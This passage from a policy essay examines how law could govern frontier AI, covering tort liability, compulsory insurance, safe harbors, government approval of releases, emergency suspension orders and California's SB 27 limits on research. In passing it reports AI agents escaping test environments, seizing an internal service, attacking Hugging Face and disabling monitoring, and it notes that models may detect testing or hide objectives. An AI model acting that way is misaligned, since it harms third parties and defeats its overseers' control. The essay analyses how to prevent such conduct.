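That would be about 3 percent of revenue for the smallest large frontier developer, but less than 0.2 percent for one with $10 billion in revenue. The figure is probably far too high for routine work, because METR was investigating an emergency and the estimate uses customer prices rather than OpenAI's own computing costs. But it suggests that a law needs to guarantee evaluators a computing budget as well as access. Without that budget, evaluators could have full access to a company's records but no practical way to read them.

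## Liability and insurance for harm done by AI

To get compensation, a person harmed by AI has to rely on tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongfully harm them. An audit may reveal that a company took too little care, but it doesn't compensate anyone the company has hurt, and the fines in the three state laws go to the state. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act gives private individuals no right to sue over a violation, but it leaves their existing rights and remedies intact. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible.

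Tort law also helps to prevent harm. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) points out. Some people want to rely heavily on tort law, including Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. He disagrees with three policy researchers who expect liability mainly to fill gaps until regulators take over.

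### What an injured person has to prove

The usual claim is negligence. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the four elements of negligence as duty, breach, causation and damage. AI complicates each of them.

California law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A developer whose own AI agents broke into a hospital's network would struggle to deny that it owed the hospital a duty of care. A duty is harder to establish when a criminal misuses a model, because courts often hesitate to hold one party liable for another's crime. Much depends on whether the misuse was foreseeable, and a company that has published a plan for stopping would-be bomb makers can't easily argue that it couldn't have foreseen them.

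To prove breach, the injured person must show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. Frontier developers have few settled practices to judge the company against, and the company holds most of the evidence. A court can order it to hand over documents, but only once someone has enough evidence to start a case.

Causation requires that the harm would not have happened anyway. If a terrorist used a model along with textbooks and a skilled accomplice, the developer will argue that the attack would have succeeded without the model. The harm must also be of a foreseeable kind, though the exact sequence of events can be bizarre. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) cites a 1949 Mississippi case in which a worker was cleaning a machine with gasoline near an open flame. A rat ran out, caught fire and ran back into the machine, igniting the fumes and killing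 the worker. His employer was liable because a fire was foreseeable, even if the way it started was not. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its agents behave erratically can't escape liability just because nobody predicted their exact route out of a test environment.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation on other grounds.

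Negligence claims require damage, so a near miss usually gives nobody a claim. Purely financial losses are also hard to recover through negligence. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents out of the area. If an AI cyberattack closed a port for a week, thousands of firms might be in the same position.

Hugging Face would find it unusually easy to prove causation, because OpenAI has published a detailed account of what its agents did. But the compensation would probably reflect the cost of investigating and repairing Hugging Face's systems, which may be tiny compared with the harm similar agents could do elsewhere.

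### The chatbot cases

Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, examined court records up to October 25, 2026, and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. The only substantive ruling came in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including one that the app's design was defective, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI later settled with several families, so no jury decided whether it had been careless.

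On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases, and private plaintiffs filed five complaints that week, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, alleges that OpenAI's negligence led to a 15-year-old's death. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that some courts have already rejected attempts to defend chatbot developers with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

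These cases may establish whether a chatbot counts as a product and what its maker owes the public, but they are a limited guide to catastrophes. Most of the victims were users, and lawyers can read their conversations with the chatbot. The family of someone who died in an epidemic might not know which model, if any, had helped to create the pathogen.

### How much care is enough

American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A company should take a precaution if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent, P, multiplied by the size of that harm, L:

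B < P × L

Suppose that isolating a test environment properly would cost $10 million and remove a 1 percent chance of a $2 billion accident. The precaution would prevent $20 million in expected damage, so skipping it would be negligent. If the accident would do only $500 million in damage, the expected savings would be $5 million, and the formula wouldn't require the precaution.

Courts rarely have figures this precise. Two honest experts could disagree by a factor of 100 about the probability of an accident that has never happened. A developer's internal risk assessment might contain the best available estimate, but that gives the company's lawyers a reason to discourage staff from writing numbers down.

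A developer's published safety framework can become evidence for either side in a lawsuit. A developer that followed a careful framework could cite it as evidence of reasonable care, especially if competitors took similar precautions. If the developer violated its framework, the injured person could argue that the company had recognized the danger and thought the safeguard practical. Neither argument would be conclusive. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, although few tug owners supplied them. A court could likewise find that frontier AI frameworks fall short of reasonable care, even if the whole industry follows similar ones.

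A legislature could make negligence claims more predictable by writing a duty of reasonable care into the statute, as SB 1047 would have done, and listing the precautions a court should consider. The RAISE Act's findings mention developers "taking due care", but its operative sections don't create a general duty of care. Adding one would settle whether developers owe such a duty and leave them free to choose new safeguards. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil objects that victims would still have to prove negligence, which may be impossible if nobody outside the company knows which precaution it missed.

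### When the damage is more than the company can pay

The formula compares the cost of a precaution with all the damage it would prevent. A company protecting its own money compares that cost with what it might have to pay, which can't exceed what it owns. The table assumes that a developer can pay at most $5 billion and that a precaution would remove a 1 percent chance of an accident.

| Damage if the accident happens | What the precaution is worth to everyone | What it saves the developer on average |
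|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $50 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $50 million |

If the precaution meant delaying a model at a cost of $200 million, the developer should accept the delay to prevent a $100 billion accident. But the delay would save the developer only $50 million on average. Once the possible damage passes $5 billion, the developer has no more financial reason to prevent a worse accident than a smaller one. The richest developers could pay far more than $5 billion, but still not enough for the worst cases. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion.

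Companies can also run out of money long before a catastrophe. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026 after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and serious revenue problems, according to Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Bankruptcy usually halts lawsuits against a company and leaves injured people waiting with its other creditors to be paid. A richer developer could try to limit its liability by putting risky work in a subsidiary with few assets. The state laws already count affiliates' revenue toward the threshold for a large frontier developer, and a liability law could similarly make the parent company responsible for harm its subsidiary causes.

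### Whether liability improves safety

Most of the evidence on whether liability prevents harm comes from medicine, and it is not very encouraging. In a 2020 review of 37 studies, published in *JAMA*, Michelle Mello and colleagues found that most showed no link between doctors' risk of being sued and the quality of care. But Bernard Black and Zenon Zabinski found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after five states capped malpractice damages in the early 2000s.

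A 2016 study by Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena may help explain the weak results. It found that caps on damages had little effect on the quality of care, but doctors seemed to respond more when states changed the standard of care the law expected of them. If AI developers respond the same way, defining what they must do could matter more than raising the damages they might pay. The comparison is loose, because doctors' insurance usually covers the damages, and careless doctors often pay little more for it than careful ones.

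Studies of consumer products have found that liability can have side effects. In 1994 Congress ended most manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once they were 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely after aircraft passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. This is a good reason to be cautious about liability when users control the danger, but it hardly applies to bystanders in an AI disaster.

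Liability can also reach the wrong company. After the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt around 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a small amount of raw material. Other suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that implant patenting fell by about a third compared with other medical devices. An AI liability law should therefore specify when, if ever, it covers cloud providers and chipmakers, because lawyers will otherwise look for any company that can still pay.

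### Making developers pay without proof of carelessness

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, however careful it was. The law already applies it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which can seriously hurt others even when the people doing them are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite, and argues that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category.

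The main advantage of strict liability is that a victim wouldn't have to identify the missing safeguard. It also covers decisions that courts rarely second-guess, such as whether to build a risky model at all. The developer, which knows more about those risks than any judge, would have to weigh them itself.

Courts might not extend strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to AI without a new statute. The traditional rule excludes activities in common use, and huge numbers of people use AI. Only a few companies train frontier models, though, so the result could depend on whether a judge considers the activity to be training a model or using one. Even under strict liability, the victim would have to prove causation.

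Strict liability can give a weaker incentive than negligence when a company can't pay for all the damage. Suppose the developer with $5 billion could buy a $60 million safeguard that would halve a 2 percent chance of a $100 billion accident. Under strict liability, the safeguard cuts the developer's expected payment from $100 million to $50 million, which saves less than the safeguard costs. Under negligence, a developer that takes the required care owes nothing, so the safeguard saves it the full $100 million. This assumes that the court can tell which safeguards the law required. The best statute might combine the two rules, with strict liability for harm that a model does on its own and a clear minimum standard backed by fines.

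### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. For these, Weil separately proposes punitive damages that would make companies pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens. When a model caused a smaller accident, the court would add an amount for the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused.

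Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, but no court could collect $1 trillion afterward. Suppose the same release has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident that costs its victim $2 million. If the court would add $1 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the developer's expected bill before release rises by $100 million:

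10% × $1 billion = $100 million

The developer could respond by preventing only the small accidents that lead to lawsuits. Weil acknowledges this problem in a reply to a reader and wants punitive damages to depend heavily on how closely the risk of the small accident is connected to the risk of catastrophe. If preventing the accident would do little to prevent the catastrophe, the damages should be lower.

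The legal obstacles are serious. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. With $2 million in compensation, that would allow about $18 million in punitive damages, less than 2 percent of the amount needed in the example. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious, reckless or fraudulent conduct.

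The same paper argues that the awards would give companies a vague and unreliable signal about what to fix. That seems right, since a jury that thought the chance of disaster was 1 in a million would award a hundredth as much as one that thought it was 1 in 10,000. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by setting payments in advance for particular events, such as an AI agent hacking into another company. But no one could sue until someone had been harmed, so even Weil's proposal would not cover near misses.

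### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims. It could also give developers an incentive to reduce risk before anything goes wrong, because an insurer that expects to pay can inspect a company and charge it more for taking risks. At a talk in February 2026, Weil proposed requiring more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities grow, according to Harvard (2026).

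Insurance can encourage safer practice, as it did in anesthesia. In the 1980s American anesthesiologists studied insurers' records of malpractice claims and found many injuries that better monitoring could have prevented. The profession adopted monitoring standards, and some insurers lowered premiums for doctors who followed them. But those insurers had thousands of claims to learn from, and nobody has such records for AI catastrophes.

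Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims more broadly. Specialist insurers do sell policies for problems such as chatbot errors. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one source thought the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that counts as catastrophic under the state laws.

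If a state immediately required AI developers to carry $10 billion of insurance, they might find no one willing to sell it, and the rule would in effect be a ban. Legislators could start with an amount insurers can provide, raise it each year, and accept a pooled fund or a parent company's guarantee in place of a policy.

The nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only part of the possible damage from an accident. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which provided more money and capped what companies could owe. Today each American nuclear site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to roughly $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. For the most serious accidents, owners give up some of their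 usual defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a version of this for frontier AI, with strict but limited liability and compulsory insurance. Sharing losses gives each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. Five developers would each have to pledge $3.2 billion to create a $16 billion fund. The largest could probably afford it, but a company with $500 million in revenue could not.

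The cap is the main weakness. Japan's government estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥23 trillion (roughly $160 billion), about ten times the American fund. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that capping what a company owes doesn't limit the harm it can cause. Nuclear safety also never depended on insurance alone, because federal regulators license reactors and can shut them down.

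*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government cover the losses private insurers can't, and charge each developer a fee based on its estimated risk. The regular fee would give developers a financial reason to reduce risk before an accident. But the government would need a credible estimate of the risk. If its estimate were ten times too low, developers would pay a tenth of the right fee and taxpayers would take on the rest.

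### Protection for companies that pass a review

A safe harbor offers legal protection to companies that meet a stated standard. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has given companies with a recognized cybersecurity program a defense against some lawsuits over data breaches. Supporters hope similar protection would persuade AI developers to accept outside review.

SB 813 began as a very generous version of this idea. The March 2025 version would have shielded anyone sued over injuries or property damage from an AI system from liability if a state-designated private body had certified the system, unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the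 developer liable. The committee's staff also worried that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

Consumer lawyers and technology associations opposed the bill for different reasons. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of reasonable care. Complete protection would therefore matter most when the standard was inadequate, which is when victims most need to be able to sue.

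McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a "rebuttable presumption". A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified system took reasonable care unless the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. That version appears in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Legislators removed it when they rebuilt the bill around a state commission, and a January 2026 Senate floor analysis no longer lists it. The enacted law, as CalMatters reproduces it, makes an audit that follows an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

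Some companies think even this goes too far. The Business Software Alliance argues in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) that companies will feel pressure to buy supposedly voluntary audits to protect themselves in court. That pressure is useful if the audits are good. Its stronger objection is that the law doesn't specify who identifies a standard or how, which a judge will need to know.

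Illinois considered much stronger protection for developers. SB 3444 would have shielded them from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion in property damage, unless they had caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety plan or, according to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, either agree to follow European safety requirements or make a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

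Illinois bill SB 3444 would have removed liability for the largest disasters, where a company's limited assets already weaken its incentive to be careful. OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, warned that intentional harm involving AI would be very hard to prove. Illinois enacted SB 315 instead.

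A more defensible safe harbor would protect a reviewed company from punitive damages but still require it to compensate victims. The protection would cover only the dangers the reviewer had examined, and a company would lose it if it hid evidence or ignored a later warning.

### Federal bills and the European rules

Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers in federal court over defective AI products. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, but only if the developers publish certain technical information.

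The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 House bill, would block states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the bill would preserve generally applicable laws. Ordinary negligence law should therefore survive, but a state strict liability rule written only for frontier developers might be easier to challenge.

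The European Union tried to change both negligence and product liability. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue careless developers. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

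The EU did pass the new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly includes software and AI and covers products that companies put on the European market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. If the technology makes either of these excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the person has shown that it is likely. Companies can still generally defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could matter a great deal for frontier models.

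The directive lets only individuals claim compensation, and it excludes damage to property used solely for business. A European company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on its own country's negligence law, without the help the withdrawn directive would have given.

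## Giving government the power to block, suspend or slow a model

Lawsuits, insurance and the three state laws all leave the decision to build or release a model with the company. If a developer told Cal OES that its next model had a one in ten chance of escaping its control, the developer could lawfully carry on unless its own framework forbade it. When nobody is sure whether a model is safe, a law requiring the state's consent would make the company wait while officials study the evidence, whereas a reporting law lets it go ahead.

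Several proposals would give government some of this power. At the weak end, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, examines models that companies choose to submit. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a much stronger proposal. California's AB 1 would let the state's Office of Emergency Services suspend a model in an emergency, and SB 27 would restrict research itself.

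| Proposal, from weakest to strongest | Trigger | Who decides | What they must show | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing (CAISI agreements, June 2026 executive order) | A company offers a model | The company | Nothing | None needed |
| Mandatory testing (Amodei's essay) | Training compute above a threshold | The law; a qualified outsider runs the tests | Nothing | Not specified |
| Power to block a release (Amodei's essay) | The outsider's findings | Government | "Unacceptable" risk in one of four areas | Safeguards against favoritism and arbitrary decisions, not spelled out |
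| Emergency suspension (AB 1) | A critical safety incident, and perhaps other dangers | Cal OES | Not stated in Bauer-Kahan's summary | Not stated in Bauer-Kahan's summary |
| Limits on research (SB 27) | Over $1 billion a year spent on frontier research, and a model above 10^25 operations | The legislature at first, then also Cal OES | No finding that a particular model is dangerous | The attorney general enforces the limits in court, where a company can defend itself |

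### Testing that a company can refuse

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems on its own. CAISI already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and according to CSIS it then signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke of an executive order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe." The order President Trump issued in June was much weaker. It set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their models.

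Voluntary testing gives officials practice, and companies may share more with a tester who can't punish them. But a company that expects a bad result can decline the test, or take it and release the model anyway.

On June 12, the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not American citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Export controls are a poor substitute for a safety law because they depend on who the user is. They can cut off a Canadian hospital while an American criminal keeps access. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the main export control statute from ordinary judicial review. Officials who lack a suitable power in an emergency will probably use an unsuitable one, which is a good reason to pass a law in advance that gives them a suitable power, with limits and a right of appeal.

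### A power to block releases

OpenAI called for government licensing of powerful models in 2023. Amodei came to support government approval later. He had favored transparency because regulators often lack the information to judge complicated tradeoffs well, and because rules written too early can miss the biggest dangers. He says Anthropic saw this in its own voluntary policies. When requirements are fixed in a list, items that matter very little can take 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. By June 2026 he thought the risks had become clear enough for binding rules.

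His plan would require outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The testers could be government staff or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of those four dangers.

The essay doesn't settle whether developers must prove a model safe or the government must prove it dangerous. In one place, Amodei would block models that "do not meet high standards of safety." In another, he would let the government act if it determines that a model presents unacceptable risks. These rules lead to different decisions only when test results are inconclusive, in which case the first would block the model and the second would allow its release. Inconclusive results will be common, because no behavioral test can rule out a hidden objective.

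A law could divide the burden of proof between testers and the developer. Testers would first have to show that a model has a dangerous ability listed in the law, which they can do by watching it succeed at a task such as breaking into a well-defended network. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards work. A model with none of the listed abilities would go ahead unless officials had specific evidence against it.

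### How far the comparison with aircraft and medicines holds

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and would model their regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration. That agency uses numerical standards. An airliner's structure must carry one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service, and do so for at least three seconds. The manufacturer must show that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds through half the exits. Engineers accept the risk of a failure that would destroy the aircraft only if they expect it less than once in a billion flight hours. Drug regulators compare patients who took the medicine with similar patients who didn't, using an outcome chosen in advance.

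Nobody can yet do the same for a frontier model. An evaluator can count how many of 100 practice networks a model breaks into, but no one knows how to convert that count into the probability of a disaster. Testing a model is also harder than load-testing metal, because criminals adapt to the model's safeguards and a capable model may detect that it is being tested. And unlike an approved drug, which stays the same molecule, a model can become far more capable when its developer gives it new tools or lets a thousand copies work together.

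Opponents of approval can therefore object that officials would be enforcing a standard of "safe enough" that doesn't exist. The objection is strong against a law that requires a single overall judgment of safety. It is weaker against a law that requires officials to determine whether skilled attackers could defeat a model's safeguards in a fixed number of days, because testers can already do that. Federal officials began certifying aircraft in 1927, decades before anyone used the one-in-a-billion figure. Their standards improved partly because they could study crashes that killed a few people at a time, and AI regulators may not be able to learn so gradually.

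#### Delay

Amodei says a drug candidate usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. He says AI went from hardly being able to program to producing most of the leading developers' software in about half that time. Boeing's 737 MAX, a revision of an existing aircraft design, took about five years from application to approval.

Most of those years go to clinical trials and engineering, which have no close equivalent in AI. Testers can run many copies of a model at once, and the outside investigators at OpenAI did useful work in six days. The main danger is a queue at an understaffed agency. Drug law partly solves this for experimental medicines. A company that wants to test a new drug in people for the first time sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. An AI law could copy this and let the regulator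 extend the period once if it gives written reasons.

Suppose again that a new model would bring in 5 percent of a $10 billion company's revenue. A 30-day wait would postpone about $41 million:

$10 billion × 5% × 30/365 ≈ $41 million

That cost is real but small compared with the state laws' threshold for catastrophic risk, $1 billion in damage. The greater weakness of automatic clearance is that an agency with too few experts might let the 30 days run out without reviewing the model.

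The 737 MAX also shows how approval can fail. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety assessment on the FAA's behalf. Two of the approved aircraft then crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, and the FAA grounded the model only after China and the European Union had done so. An AI regulator would need testers who don't work for the developer, and the power to withdraw an approval quickly.

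#### Models that never go on sale

Amodei's essay describes a power over release and deployment, but a rule tied to release would miss models like the unreleased one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. This gap is a particular problem for automated research, one of the four dangers he names, because most of that research happens inside the company.

Aviation and drug law don't have this gap. A manufacturer needs an experimental certificate before it can fly a prototype, and the 30-day rule for medicines applies before the first volunteer takes a dose. If taken seriously, these comparisons support some control before internal use. AB 1's risk assessment before internal use partly meets that aim, but Bauer-Kahan's summary doesn't mention that the state must agree at that point.

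### Emergency orders

Newsom vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024 and asked for one in 2026. The preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents that defeated companies' security, sometimes by working together. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. Only months before the order, CSIS had concluded that the "kill switch" no longer had much support.

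SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, while AB 1 would let Cal OES order them to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek. The state needs both measures, because an order achieves nothing if the company can't carry it out. Cal OES could also use an order to obtain information about an incident.

The bill would give officials time to use the power by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken over an internal service, and it restarted its tests on July 7. If AB 1 had been in force and had covered the takeover, the report would have been due on July 6. Cal OES would have had about a day to order OpenAI to keep the tests off, and the attack on Hugging Face might not have happened.

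#### How sure officials should be

Officials with only a day to decide can't wait for proof. If the shutdown is treated as the precaution, the negligence formula gives a rough guide to how sure they should be before ordering one. A complete two-week shutdown would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue at most about $384 million in sales.

| Harm that the order would prevent | Probability at which a two-week shutdown pays for itself |
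|---|---|
| $1 billion | 38% |
| $10 billion | 4% |
| $100 billion | 0.4% |

These figures hold only if the order is certain to prevent the harm, and they leave out customers' losses. Even so, if officials had to show that a disaster was more likely than not, they couldn't act in the cases they fear most. A low standard of proof will produce mistaken orders, so the orders should be short. A law might allow a two-week suspension on reasonable suspicion and require the state to persuade a judge before extending it.

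Aviation has a workable appeals process. When the FAA suspends a pilot's or airline's certificate immediately, the holder has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there was really an emergency. The board must rule on that question within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. A prompt appeal like this should also resolve most doubts about due process. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a federal power to halt dangerous surface mining before any hearing, partly because mine operators could get a prompt hearing afterward.

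#### Writing an order that works

Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that the state could shut models down "if the risks are too high," which is a much broader power than containing an incident that has already begun. Companies deserve to know which power the law grants. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI commentary for corporate risk officers, criticizes the current proposals for not defining what evidence would trigger a shutdown and not requiring anyone to test the procedure. Both faults are easy to fix. The law could permit an emergency order after the same observable events that should trigger an incident report, such as a model disabling its monitoring. Developers could rehearse a shutdown once a year with an outside evaluator watching.

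Shutting down a widely used model could itself hurt people, for instance if a hospital relied on it. Officials should have to choose the narrowest order that would contain the danger. In July, that order would have stopped one set of tests, and no customer would have noticed.

#### Models that anyone can download

No order can recall a model after its developer has published the weights. Cal OES could tell hosting companies to take down their copies, which would slow the spread, but copies on private computers would keep running. For these models, the only effective check comes before publication. It should also be stricter, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards with a little more training. A strict check would, however, limit outside researchers, who learn a great deal from open models.

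California can't stop a developer in Hangzhou from publishing an open model. If foreign open models match an American model a few months later, blocking the American release delays access to its abilities by only those months. That delay helps in cybersecurity, because defenders can use it to find and repair flaws. It helps less against biological weapons, where Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

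Open models raise the hardest constitutional question as well. Federal appeals courts have treated source code as a form of expression, and American judges are very suspicious of any law that makes people get permission before they publish. But judges have also upheld limits aimed at what code does. In 2001, an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. A developer would have a much weaker speech claim against an order to halt a training run or an internal test, since neither involves publishing anything. A cautious drafter could put the power to block a release and the power to halt training or testing in separate clauses, so that a court could strike down one and keep the other.

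### Limits on research itself

SB 27, introduced by Senator Josh Becker, would regulate how fast the largest developers can improve their models. In *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describe two mechanisms that would start on April 1, 2027. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

- A cap on research computing would limit the share of its computing power that a developer could devote to frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research.
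- A waiting period would begin whenever a developer finished changing a model's weights. Until it ended, the developer could train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it, or use it for safety and security work. It could not use the model to automate frontier research.

Under the waiting period, customers could use a model before the company's own researchers could use it to develop its successor, which reverses the usual order. That makes SB 27 one of the few proposals designed to address dangers that arise inside a company. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version, which Amodei announced in November.

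Developers would also publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities, their division of computing power, and employees' accounts of how much AI speeds up their work. From July 2027, Cal OES could require developers to devote a minimum share of computing power to safety and could use other measures to slow progress. Mowshowitz thinks these could include absolute limits on capability. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter.

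The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the waiting period blank, so how strict it would be is still undecided. A cap on the share of computing power used for research also weakens as a company grows. If a developer uses 60 percent of its computing power for research and the state sets the limit at 40 percent, research computing falls by a third at first. But if the company then doubles its total computing power, it can use a third more for research than it did before the law. A developer could therefore loosen its own limit by selling more of its services. A cap on the absolute amount would avoid this, but officials would have to keep revising it as chips and methods improved.

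Lifland and colleagues worry most about an exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 operations. A company could do its research with newly trained models just under that line, and they think such models may already be better than the larger, older ones that a delay of several months would allow. Startups could also use the biggest developers' models for research without any waiting period, and those developers might then get the results. Each developer would choose how to measure its own computing power. Independent verification would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not audit before then. During those 18 months the cap would mainly restrain honest companies, so verification should start on the same day as the cap.

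The fines are heavier than SB 53's. They could reach $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, per violation per day. The bill leaves that percentage blank too.

The timetable is tight. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on January 4, less than three months before the cap would start. To take effect on time, SB 27 would need the two-thirds vote required for urgent legislation. Lifland and colleagues fear that even an April start may be too late, because one of them expects AI to surpass human AI researchers around May 2027 and the others expect it later that year. They hope the bill could buy "quite optimistically, a year or so." Their forecasts are unusually early, and the case for accepting such a rough law is much weaker for anyone who expects AI to take five years to surpass human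 researchers.

#### Rivals at home and abroad

Critics of frontier rules often argue that they protect the biggest companies from competition. Mowshowitz replies that the meaningful restrictions in AB 1 and SB 27 apply only to frontier developers, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be worse off. He is right about SB 27, which exempts anyone who spends less than $1 billion a year on frontier research. The criticism is stronger against compulsory approval. Anthropic could easily afford a $5 million test that could ruin a startup, so Amodei's plan might favor his own company unless the largest developers paid into a common fund for testing.

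Foreign competition is a harder objection to answer. If Chinese developers are less than a year behind, slowing American companies by a year could eliminate their lead. Amodei would coordinate rules among democracies and deny advanced chips to their adversaries, but a state government can't do either. Supporters of SB 27 hope it would give Washington and other governments time to reach wider agreements. How much the lead matters depends partly on which danger a legislator has in mind, since it matters a great deal for military power but does nothing to protect people if an American developer loses control of its own model.

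#### Capability limits and an outright ban

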